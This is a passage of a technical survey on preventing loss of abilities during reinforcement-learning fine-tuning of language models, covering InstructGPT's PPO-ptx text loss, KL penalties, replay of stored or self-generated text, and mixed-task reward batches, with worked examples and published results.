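Part of the zero-shot loss may have been a change of style. In one DROP example, the correct answer is "25 to 44", the second-largest age group in a city. A model that people have rewarded for helpful replies might write "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", which is right but scores only about half for word overlap. Solved examples in the prompt show the model that a bare answer is wanted, which training on web pages does not teach. This is conjecture, but it fits the pattern better than supposing that the 6-billion-parameter model could read a paragraph in one kind of test and not in the other.

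Ouyang and colleagues chose the weight by watching SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recoveries on those two tests slightly overstate the benefit. But scores on other tests also recovered, so the effect is more than tuning to two benchmarks. On QuAC, a test of conversational question answering, the 175-billion-parameter model's few-shot score fell from 45.38 to 36.00 with PPO and was 46.99 with PPO-ptx.

### The weight, the amount of text and the cost

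The researchers tried a range of weights for the ordinary-text objective on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At weights of 20 or more, the drops in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP disappeared. Higher weights lowered the reward, but not by much at the chosen value of 27.8, and human ratings of the model hardly depended on the exact weight. The best weight differed from task to task, but 27.8 seemed to work at every size from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. This was convenient because a sweep at the largest size would have taken a great deal of compute.

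They also varied the number of text examples per response while keeping the weight fixed. Using more examples makes the estimate of the text gradient less noisy without changing its average. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 8 per response to 32 halves it. With 4 per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during the run, even though the model was training on that text. This is probably because the weight of 27.8 multiplies the noise as well as the signal, and noisy updates in the wrong direction do damage. Using 32 per response gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but made training several times longer. The researchers settled on 8, which doubled the training time compared with a run without the text.

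Although adding text doubled the training time, the run still used little compute compared with pretraining. The 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run, including both RL and text, used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. But InstructGPT's RL stage was short. Some developers now devote a far larger share of their compute to RL, and an auxiliary loss that doubles the compute for that stage would be much harder for them to justify.

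The text loss slowed the decline but did not stop it permanently. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with three random seeds, it initially scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, but both scores fell slightly below GPT-3's as training continued. If the balance between the two gradients had stabilised, the scores should have levelled off. A weight that preserves scores in a short run may therefore be too low for a longer one.

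Strengthening the run's existing KL penalty, a simpler remedy, was not enough to restore the lost abilities. The researchers removed the text loss from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training and gradually raised the KL coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell heavily. The penalty in this experiment measured divergence from GPT-3, but using the supervised model instead gave similar results, so the choice of reference model was not the problem. They concluded that the pretraining data were essential, which makes sense because the penalty acts only on responses to the RL prompts.

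InstructGPT still needed the KL penalty with the text loss in place. Human ratings were best at a KL coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes on customer prompts, which learning to predict web pages well presumably does little to prevent.

The text also made training more stable. Without it, every 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter run with a learning rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$ diverged. With it, results depended less on the learning rate. This practical advantage would not show up in final benchmark scores. It also makes those scores harder to compare, because a developer who adds a text loss can then raise the learning rate, and higher learning rates tend to cause more forgetting.

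### Unwanted habits that came back with the text

The text loss pulls the model towards whatever the documents contain, including the things that alignment training was meant to remove. The clearest sign is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. An automatic grader judged the share of true answers, and the share that were both true and informative, since a model can avoid falsehood by declining to answer. The researchers used three prompts: a few solved questions, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and the two together. The 175-billion models scored as follows, in per cent:

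| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples: true | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Examples: true and informative | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction: true | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Instruction: true and informative | 22.6 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both: true | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| Both: true and informative | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With the combined prompt, adding the text loss reduced the share of true answers from 94.4% for PPO to 61.0% for PPO-ptx, cancelling about two thirds of PPO's gain over GPT-3. That drop isn't typical, because with either half of the prompt alone it was only about four to six points. With the instruction alone, PPO-ptx even gave more answers that were both true and informative than PPO did. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, however, the text loss cancelled the whole gain when the prompt contained solved examples. GPT-3's answers were true 31.2%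 of the time, PPO's 54.6% and PPO-ptx's 29.7%.

In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic measure overstated the PPO models' gains. If so, it may also have overstated the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx. Human graders found smaller improvements over GPT-3, but both they and the automatic measure rated one model, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx, slightly worse than GPT-3.

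Measures of bias also moved back towards GPT-3's scores, which looks like an improvement here. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs compare pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a pronoun. The score is the entropy of the model's choice between them, with a maximum of 1 bit when it has no preference. On Winogender, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.735, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, the figures were 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. By this measure, RL made the model more one-sided, and the text loss restored GPT-3's scores almost exactly. But when the prompt asked for respectful language, PPO-ptx scored 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, lower than PPO or GPT-3.

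So the text loss restored GPT-3's habits, good and bad, along with its reading comprehension. The researchers acknowledged that their method might make undesirable behaviour more likely where the pretraining data contain it, and suggested filtering toxic material out of the text or adding synthetic instructions to it. The reward represented labellers' preferences, and adding the text loss made no large difference to which outputs they preferred, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A developer who looked only at preferences would therefore have missed both the abilities lost during RL and the side effects of adding the text loss.

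### Selected samples instead of raw text

Kimi K2, a much newer and larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses this method. It has about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an RL stage that combined mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, following complex instructions, safety, and open-ended writing that the model judged itself, all in one run. The developers added what they call a PTX loss, after InstructGPT's, but used high-quality samples they had selected by hand instead of a random sample of pretraining documents. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and to reduce overfitting to the limited set of tasks in the run.

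The rest of the objective shows why such a loss might be useful. For each problem, the previous version of the policy writes a group of responses. Let $A$ be a response's reward minus the group's mean reward, and let $\Delta$ be the change in its log-probability since that previous version. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(A - \tau \Delta)^2\big],$$

averaged over responses and problems. The loss is zero when every $\Delta$ equals $A/\tau$, so a larger $\tau$ means smaller changes. But the comparison is with the previous policy, not with a frozen copy from before RL. Each round starts from a new anchor, and many small moves can add up to a large one. Apart from the rewards themselves, the PTX samples are the only fixed standard in this objective.

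The developers report that the PTX loss substantially improved generalisation across domains, but they give no loss weight, mixing ratio or scores from a run without it. Kimi K2 did well on a wide range of benchmarks for a model of its time, but it also had a new optimiser, rewritten pretraining data and a large collection of synthetic tool-use examples, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the loss. *Kimi K2* is therefore very weak evidence of how much the loss helped, though it is good evidence that a leading developer thought it worth using in 2025.

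Which kind of text is better depends largely on whether the developers know which abilities they want to protect. Random pretraining text covers abilities that nobody thought to list, but roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the corpus, so rare abilities get little practice. If one document in a thousand exercises some skill, a PPO-ptx minibatch of 512 contains half such a document on average, about 60% of the steps contain none, and the whole run contains about 2,000. With hand-selected samples, the developers can raise that share to one document in twenty, or about 26 per step. They can also leave out toxic text and common misconceptions, and can include instructions with good answers, which might have helped with zero-shot DROP.

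A selected collection protects only the abilities that its selectors thought to include. If the collection is small, the model may also memorise it. After enough repeats, the model may predict the samples almost perfectly, and the loss then produces almost no gradient, even if the broader ability behind them is declining. GPT-3's corpus was large enough to make this unlikely. If the samples are responses by people or by another model, the PTX loss is the same as ordinary SFT on such responses, which caused severe forgetting in some of the experiments described earlier. This may not matter at a low weight, but at a high weight the loss could start to cause forgetting instead of preventing it.

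A team that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has no access to the pretraining data. It can use public web text instead, but developers of recent models have already filtered and rewritten their data, so web text may be worse than what the model originally learned from. Training on it could make the model worse. For such teams, a curated collection is often the only realistic option.

### Tests and variants from 2026

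In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the idea under more controlled conditions, on much smaller models. They treat pretraining, SFT and RL as a single run in which only the mixture of data changes. Their RL step uses the same likelihood loss as the text. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks them, and if a share $\hat p$ is correct, each correct response enters the loss with weight $1/\hat p$ and each wrong one with weight zero. With two correct responses out of eight, each correct one counts four times. Pretraining documents enter with a weight of 1 on every token. The share of these documents in the mixture therefore controls how strongly old abilities are protected, as $\gamma$ does in PPO-ptx.

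In a controlled experiment, researchers pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and used RL to teach them reasoning puzzles. A second, smaller collection of text included worked solutions showing the reasoning steps. In conventional staged training, the model finished with this collection before RL began. In unified training, the researchers mixed it into the last part of pretraining and kept it in the mixture throughout RL. For the same total compute, unified training reached higher accuracy on the puzzles, and the model solved more of them at least once in 16 attempts. The paper also reports that unified training can preserve broader capabilities. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text during RL, because the two methods already differed before RL started. The added text also taught skills that the puzzles need, so the gains on puzzles are little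 evidence that random documents would protect unrelated abilities.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) combined RL with text from only the rewarded subject, maths. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and, in one experiment, averaged a GRPO update with a supervised update on written maths solutions at every step. Supervised training alone lowered the average score on six non-maths benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL alone and the combination both left it essentially unchanged. This suggests that a PTX loss on curated answers need not cause forgetting when it is added to RL.

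The experiment can't show that the text protected general ability, because RL alone wasn't damaging it. The written solutions did increase the share of maths problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. On that measure, training on them alongside RL beat every other recipe that used one written solution per problem, including SFT followed by RL. Likelihood training on varied material may therefore be more useful for preserving variety within the rewarded subject than for protecting abilities outside it, at least when RL alone doesn't damage those abilities.

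*ZeroHero* (2026) applies a related method to small language agents. These agents are rewarded for their actions, so their language can get worse without affecting the reward. During RL, a penalty applied only to language tokens, not action tokens, keeps the agent's language close to that of a frozen supervised model. At intervals the RL pauses and the agent trains on expert responses, while a copy of the current policy serves as an anchor for its actions. This keeps the training on expert text from undoing what the agent has just learned from the reward. PPO-ptx has no equivalent of this last safeguard. It adds the reward and text gradients together in every step, and only the weight $\gamma$ limits how much the text training interferes with learning from the reward.

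### A likelihood term in preference optimisation

Some developers add a similar-looking term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), partly for a different reason. DPO does without a separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. With the extra term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

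where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part depends only on the gap between the two responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 15 and that of the preferred response by 5, the gap widens and the loss falls, although the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than before. The second part prevents this by rewarding the model for keeping the preferred response probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues used such a term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), dividing it by the length of the response, and Meta adopted a version for Llama 3 in the same year. Mathematically it is a text loss like the one in PPO-ptx, but the text consists of good answers to the main task. It keeps those answers from becoming unlikely and steadies the training, and it protects translation or programming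 only if the preferred responses happen to include some.

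## Is it enough to keep the model close to its original outputs?

The usual KL penalty keeps a model close to its original outputs only on the reward task's prompts. Matching the original model on other prompts is a different objective, and it can affect abilities outside the task very differently.

### What the penalty constrains

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that makes the difference precise. Let $\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward on an earlier task, $B$ the range of possible rewards and $H$ the maximum length of a response in tokens. Then

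$$\big|\eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi_\theta)\big| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the current one, on prompts from the earlier task and text that the old policy wrote. With a reward of 0 or 1 and responses of 500 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token guarantees that accuracy changes by at most 16 points. At 0.004 the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

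The bound is too loose for setting a threshold, but it shows that divergence on the *old* prompts has to stay small. A similar bound holds for reverse KL on the same prompts, because the proof uses total variation distance, which is symmetric. Keeping divergence small on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless they are similar to the old ones. This may be why divergence on the new prompts predicted forgetting so unevenly in the experiments described earlier.

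### A two-parameter example

Take a model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both zero before RL. Its outputs on the reward task depend on their sum, $u = a + b$. The reward is $u$ and the penalty is $\beta u^2/2$, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. Another ability depends on $a$ alone and loses $a^2/2$. Training maximises

$$J(a,b) = (a+b) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(a+b)^2.$$

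The objective's slope is the same for $a$ and $b$, so gradient training from zero raises them equally until $u = 1/\beta$. A replay loss on the other ability subtracts $c\,a^2/2$ from the objective. Training can then stop only where both slopes are zero, which requires $1 - \beta u = 0$ (from $b$) and $1 - \beta u - ca = 0$ (from $a$). Since $c$ is positive, $a$ must be zero.

| Objective | $a$ | $b$ | Reward | Loss of other ability |
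|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 4$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$, plus replay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty has the same value at $a = b = 0.5$ as at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, because both give the same outputs on the reward task. Raising $\beta$ protects the other ability only by limiting all change. Much the same happened in InstructGPT's KL sweep, where the reward fell sharply and the lost abilities still didn't fully return.

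The example assumes that the model can earn the reward without changing the other ability. If the reward task depended on $a$ alone, adding replay with $c = 1$ would cut the reward from 1 to 0.5 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. Doubling $\beta$ would do the same, so replay would have no advantage.

It also assumes that nothing else depends on $b$. If a third ability has a loss of $b^2/2$ and no examples in the replay data, adding replay raises its loss from 0.125 to 0.5. Replay can therefore move damage from a protected ability to an unprotected one, which is a reason to vary the replay prompts and to test abilities they don't cover.

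### The policy's own outputs or stored examples

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on five recent visual reasoning tasks one after another, using GRPO with and without the usual KL penalty. The tasks included medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on each task just after training on it and again at the end of the sequence.

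| Model | KL penalty | Just after training | At the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| 4 billion parameters | No | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| 2 billion parameters | No | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. I think this is slightly too harsh because the drop was smaller with the penalty at both sizes. But a model that learns less also has less to lose, and the smaller model ended up worse with the penalty than without it. This is roughly what the two-parameter example predicts for a larger $\beta$.

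Experiments with game-playing agents give a cleaner comparison. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested two auxiliary losses that differ only in which situations they cover:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{stored}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big].$$

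Kickstarting ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}}$) trains the current agent to match the pretrained agent in situations the current agent gets into, as the usual KL penalty does for a language model. Behavioural cloning ($\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$) trains it to match the pretrained agent in situations stored from pretraining, as replay does. Both use forward KL, so the direction of the KL can't explain any difference between them.

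In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms full of traps, the researchers pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms beyond it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the start. With ordinary fine-tuning, the agent lost much of its skill in Room 7 before it got back there. Behavioural cloning preserved that skill and led to better play overall. Kickstarting failed completely because it kept the agent close to the pretrained policy's behaviour in the early rooms, which that policy had never learned. Behavioural cloning also helped a simulated robot arm that already knew the last two of four steps. The arm completed all four steps 80% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning did about as badly as training from scratch.

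Kickstarting did best in NetHack, a long dungeon game with random layouts. The pretrained agent imitated a strong hand-written bot and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, but fine-tuning with kickstarting raised its score above 10,000. The pretrained agent behaved sensibly in early situations, so matching it there did no harm. But kickstarting struggled to preserve the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon. The agent's early games never reached the puzzle, so the kickstarting loss was never applied there. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle using the bot's recorded games.

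Of these results, the Sokoban one is most like a language model losing its French during maths training, because in both cases the training doesn't include the situations where the ability matters. The analogy is limited because Wołczyk and colleagues cared only about skills that the agent would need later in the same game, and none of their networks was very large. They also warn that any of these losses can do harm if the pretrained policy is poor, because the losses keep the agent close to that policy.

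*ZeroHero* gives a similar warning for language agents. Its language anchor resembles kickstarting because it applies forward KL to tokens that the current agent has written. Its separate auxiliary phases use stored expert responses instead.

The results are mixed. With the anchor and the auxiliary phases, a 10-million-parameter agent completed 67.2% of tasks in a simulated shop, compared with 50.0% for plain PPO. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, a 5-million-parameter agent averaged 15.4, compared with 14.3 for plain PPO. But plain PPO did better in a household environment where agents had to ask about unclear instructions. It solved 56 of 60 validation tasks (93.3%), while the agent trained with the anchor and auxiliary phases solved 50 (83.3%).

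The anchor itself may have caused this loss. In the household environment, it covered the agent's commands as well as its questions, and it tied both to a starting policy that solved only half the tasks. The experiments can't confirm this, because every run used either both the anchor and the auxiliary phases or neither. The clearest evidence that the method preserves language comes from Crafter, where 72% of plain PPO's responses repeated the marker that introduces an action, compared with 3% of the protected agent's. However, the plain PPO agent had trained for nearly twice as many steps, so the comparison is uneven.

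### Does the direction of KL matter?

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares the two KL directions during RL. In its experiments, Qwen3 models trained on maths and then on open-ended chat, where a reward model scored the responses. The table's scores are relative. For maths, 100 means the model kept its whole score and 0 means it lost as much as with plain GRPO. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is plain GRPO's score after it. CoKL, the correctness-conditioned method introduced earlier, preserves only the relative probabilities of correct answers.

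| Model size | Maths: reverse KL | Maths: forward KL | Maths: CoKL | Chat: reverse KL | Chat: forward KL | Chat: CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68.4 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 85.2 | 92.6 | 100.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 26.4 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 101.8 | 98.1 | 101.5 |
| 4 billion | −340.1 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 78.3 | 101.7 | 104.0 |

Forward KL preserved more maths ability than reverse KL at every model size, though the difference was small for the smallest model. The 4-billion-parameter model's score of −340 means that reverse KL did worse than no penalty at all, but the scale exaggerates how much worse. If plain GRPO had lost two points of maths accuracy, that score would mean a loss of about nine points.

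The direction of the KL mattered more than whether the loss covered all answers or only correct ones. Ordinary forward KL on correct answers alone retained 73.6, 73.3 and 43.1 at the three sizes, close to the results for all answers. The CoKL loss has two parts. The first raises the probability of the reference model's correct answers, and the second stops this from also raising the total probability of being correct. Almost all the protection came from the first part. Removing it from the 1.7-billion-parameter model's training reduced maths retention from 75.1 to 3.9, while removing the second part barely affected maths and lowered the chat score from 101.5 to 98.4.

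Forward KL probably works better because of how the responses are sampled. Training estimates reverse KL from the current policy's responses, so once the policy stops producing some kind of solution, that solution no longer appears in the batch and the penalty can't bring it back. Forward KL uses the frozen model's responses, which stay in the data whatever the policy does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proposes a compromise that keeps the reverse-KL objective but mixes a small share of old examples into each batch, so the old behaviour stays in the training data even when the policy rarely produces it. The method reweights the samples to keep the average gradient the same, and caps the weights so that a few examples don't dominate an update.

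Forward KL has a cost of its own if developers apply it to the reward task's prompts. Say the reference model answers correctly with probability $q$ and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The best achievable probability of a correct answer is then

$$Z_{\text{reverse}} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}.$$

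If the reference model answers correctly half the time ($q = 0.5$) and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy is correct 99.995% of the time under reverse KL but only 95% under forward KL, because forward KL heavily penalises a policy that stops giving the reference model's wrong answers. This is the formal case for CoKL, whose optimum is 100% correct. The conflict between matching the reference model and answering correctly is much weaker when the loss is applied to separate replay prompts. The loss may still preserve old mistakes on those prompts, but it affects the new task only through the shared parameters.

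### The model's own writing as replay data

Developers who lack the original pretraining data need another source of replay examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses text generated by the model itself. Before fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model generates text freely, and training then includes a loss on that text. Next-token prediction on these samples minimises forward KL from the frozen copy to the model in training, by the same decomposition as for PPO-ptx's text loss. The expected gradient of this loss is zero at the start of training, because the model still matches the frozen copy, whereas a loss on web text can pull the model towards the web text from the first step.

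The researchers also tried computing the KL divergence directly at each token by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token. This gives the same gradient on average as ordinary next-token prediction, but with less noise, because next-token prediction treats the one token the frozen copy happened to choose as the only right answer. They tested the method on a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on educational web pages and then trained on mathematical text. The direct version caused the least forgetting, and it worked about as well on self-generated text as on real pretraining data.

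The most realistic experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained by SFT on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, with no user question, the model wrote text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report and some Python code. The researchers measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Direct KL almost eliminated it, both on self-generated text and on public text collected for another model, OLMo 3. Next-token prediction on the OLMo text made forgetting worse than in a run without replay. This gives a team without the original pretraining data a good reason to train the new model to match the old model's probabilities on public text instead of training it to predict the text itself.

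The tests covered knowledge but not conversation, so it is unclear whether document-like samples also preserve how the model behaves as an assistant. All the experiments used supervised training. The closest equivalents in RL are the adaptive method described below and CoKL, which stores the reference model's own answers and checks them automatically for correctness.

Marek and colleagues found two limits on learning without forgetting, one of which is capacity. They trained 6-million-parameter models on English and then on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish and keep its English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not do both, and stronger replay only made it learn less Spanish. It had no spare capacity like the $b$ in the two-parameter example. This could matter in practice because developers now train some small models on tens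 of thousands of tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. RL on a few thousand problems probably adds much less new information than learning a language, so capacity may be less of a constraint there, but these experiments didn't test that.

The other limit is the learning rate. Lower rates reduced forgetting both with and without replay, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same result. With replay, a high rate caused much less forgetting, so training finished sooner despite the extra data. If this carries over to RL, an auxiliary objective could speed up training as well as improve retention. But most of these models had fewer than 50 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for a large model is uncertain.

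### Replaying only what the model is losing

A constant replay loss pulls the model back even when nothing is going wrong. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) made the pull depend on whether the model was losing a particular stored response. They aimed to preserve different ways of solving maths problems, not abilities outside maths.

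In theory, the standard objective lets equally rewarded methods, such as algebra and diagrams, both survive, but in real runs one of them often disappears. The researchers reproduced this with a toy policy that chose among 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones. Each update used only 8 to 32 samples, so one group would by chance appear more often, receive more reinforcement, and then appear even more often. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that batches averaged less than one example of it. The runs included a KL penalty, but only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates.

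To prevent this, the method stores solutions in advance. The original model answers each training problem 128 times, a program keeps the correct answers, and an algorithm selects up to three that differ most in meaning. During GRPO, the training code compares each stored solution's probability under the original and current models. If $b$ is the average fall in log-probability per token, the replay loss for that solution has weight

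$$g = \max(1 - e^{-b},\, 0).$$

A solution that has become more likely gets a weight of zero. An average fall of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a fall of 1 gives 0.63. Applied token by token, the same formula concentrates the correction on the steps that have become least likely. The frozen model is already in memory for the KL penalty, so the comparison needs no extra network.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. They counted a correct solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. Plain GRPO caused the models to forget many of the original model's solutions, while with adaptive replay they forgot between 0% and 4%, including on problems outside the training set. Constant replay preserved about as many solutions as adaptive replay but limited learning. For the larger model, average accuracy on six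 maths benchmarks was 37.9% with GRPO, 37.6% with constant replay and 41.2% with adaptive replay.

Replacing the gradual weight with an on-off switch reduced accuracy to 39.3% and kept the model very close to the original throughout training. Small random declines are common, and the switch applies the full weight in response to each one.

The evidence that adaptive replay helps the model solve more problems is weaker than the evidence on forgetting. With eight attempts per problem, it beat GRPO by 1.5 points on average for the small model and 0.9 for the larger one. Most of that gain comes from AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark, where it amounts to three problems for the small model and two for the larger one. The method also can't restore a solution that it never stored. The weighting isn't specific to maths, so developers could store translations or summaries instead, but they would need a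 way to check that the stored responses are good.

### Protection without any old examples

Some developers can't store or generate suitable examples for an old task, perhaps because its data are private. Luo and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence on old prompts with a penalty on changes to the weights. Near the old parameters $\tilde\theta$, that divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

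where $F_k$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly parameter $k$ affects the old outputs. An established method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates these values and uses this sum as its penalty. In Wołczyk and colleagues' game experiments, EWC beat unprotected fine-tuning, though other retention methods always did better. Estimating $F_k$ requires old data and extra computation, so Luo and colleagues use a shortcut. They assume that the parameters that moved most while the model was learning a task are the ones that matter most to it, and penalise further changes to those.

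On the five visual tasks, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, the best of the other RL algorithms tested. It also improved abilities the model had before the task sequence, raising its average on a set of outside benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3. Plain GRPO lowered that average to 53.1, a larger loss than in most of the RL runs described earlier.

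The theory only partly explains this success. It leads to a penalty on squared changes, but that version reached just 57.4% on the five tasks. The good result came from penalising the absolute size of each change, which keeps most of the selected parameters almost fixed. The method uses earlier RL stages to determine what to protect, so it protects nothing during the first stage and would not help a developer planning a single RL run on maths.

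## What happens when the other abilities get rewards of their own?

Rewarding the other abilities can improve them as well as preserve them, so developers often include prompts for many abilities in the same training run and score each ability in its own way. Most developers do this to improve all the abilities at once, and preserving existing ones is a by-product.

### One mixed batch, step by step

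*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a 30-billion-parameter open model, describes how each batch was built. Before RL, the model attempted every task, and the developers removed those it always solved. Each training step used 128 prompts, with a fixed share from each domain, and the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, or 2,048 per step. Early batches contained mostly easy tasks, and the tasks became harder over the run.

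The scoring depended on the prompt. If the task was to summarise a document in a required data format, a program checked whether the output matched it. Another program checked simple constraints on a response, and a language model judged whether responses followed subtler instructions spread over a conversation. A language model also judged answers to questions that drew on at least five documents. For office tasks such as scheduling a meeting, the software carried out the model's actions on test databases and compared the result with the correct final state.

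GRPO then compared the 16 responses to each prompt with one another. If 12 of the 16 summaries fitted the format, each of the 12 got an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other four got −1.73. If only 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem were right, each right answer got +1.73 and each wrong one got −0.58. GRPO never compares a summary with a maths answer, so pass-or-fail checks and scores out of five can share a batch. The training code then combined the gradients from all 2,048 responses and updated the model once.

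Dividing by the standard deviation puts different rewards on a common scale, but it can also magnify noise. If 16 essays score between 3.9 and 4.1, and the differences come mostly from an inconsistent judge, dividing makes them count as much as the difference between right and wrong maths answers. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the mean without dividing. This avoids magnifying the noise, but a reward with ten times the range then has ten times the influence.

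Like the text loss, a rewarded task has a stronger effect on training as an ability declines. If the model succeeds on a task 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a failure, and the rest produce no gradient. If its success rate falls to 90%, about 81% of groups contain one. NVIDIA's developers, however, removed the tasks that the model always solved at the start. Those tasks teach the model nothing at first, but they exercise abilities it could later lose. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a partial safeguard in *Nemotron-Cascade*. After each pass through their maths data, they dropped the problems that the model had solved every time, but gave each one a 1% chance of returning in case the model forgot how to solve it.

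### Transfer, interference and gradient conflict

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients that raise the average reward on tasks A and B. If half the batch comes from each task, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the reward on B by about

$$\Delta R_B \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\lVert g_B\rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B\right).$$

The term $\lVert g_B\rVert^2$ is the effect of B's own examples and is never negative. The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the effect of A's examples on B. Researchers call this effect transfer when it is positive and interference, or gradient conflict, when it is negative.

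Take a model with two parameters, in which the maths gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the instruction-following gradient is $(-1, 2)$. Their dot product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = -1$, so they conflict. The changes in reward, in units of the step size, are:

| Training data | Update | Maths | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | (3, 1) | +10 | −1 |
| Instruction following only | (−1, 2) | −1 | +5 |
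| Half of each | (1, 1.5) | +4.5 | +2 |

When the tasks are mixed, instruction following improves instead of getting worse, even though the tasks conflict. Maths improves less than half as fast, mostly because the batch contains half as much maths. The conflict itself reduces the improvement by only 0.5.

But including a task does not guarantee that the model keeps the ability. If the maths gradient were six times as large, the mixed update would be $(8.5, 4)$, and instruction following would get worse by 0.5 even though it made up half the batch. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models to judge answers, attributes a seesaw effect in mixed RL, where some domains improve while others decline, to this kind of imbalance.

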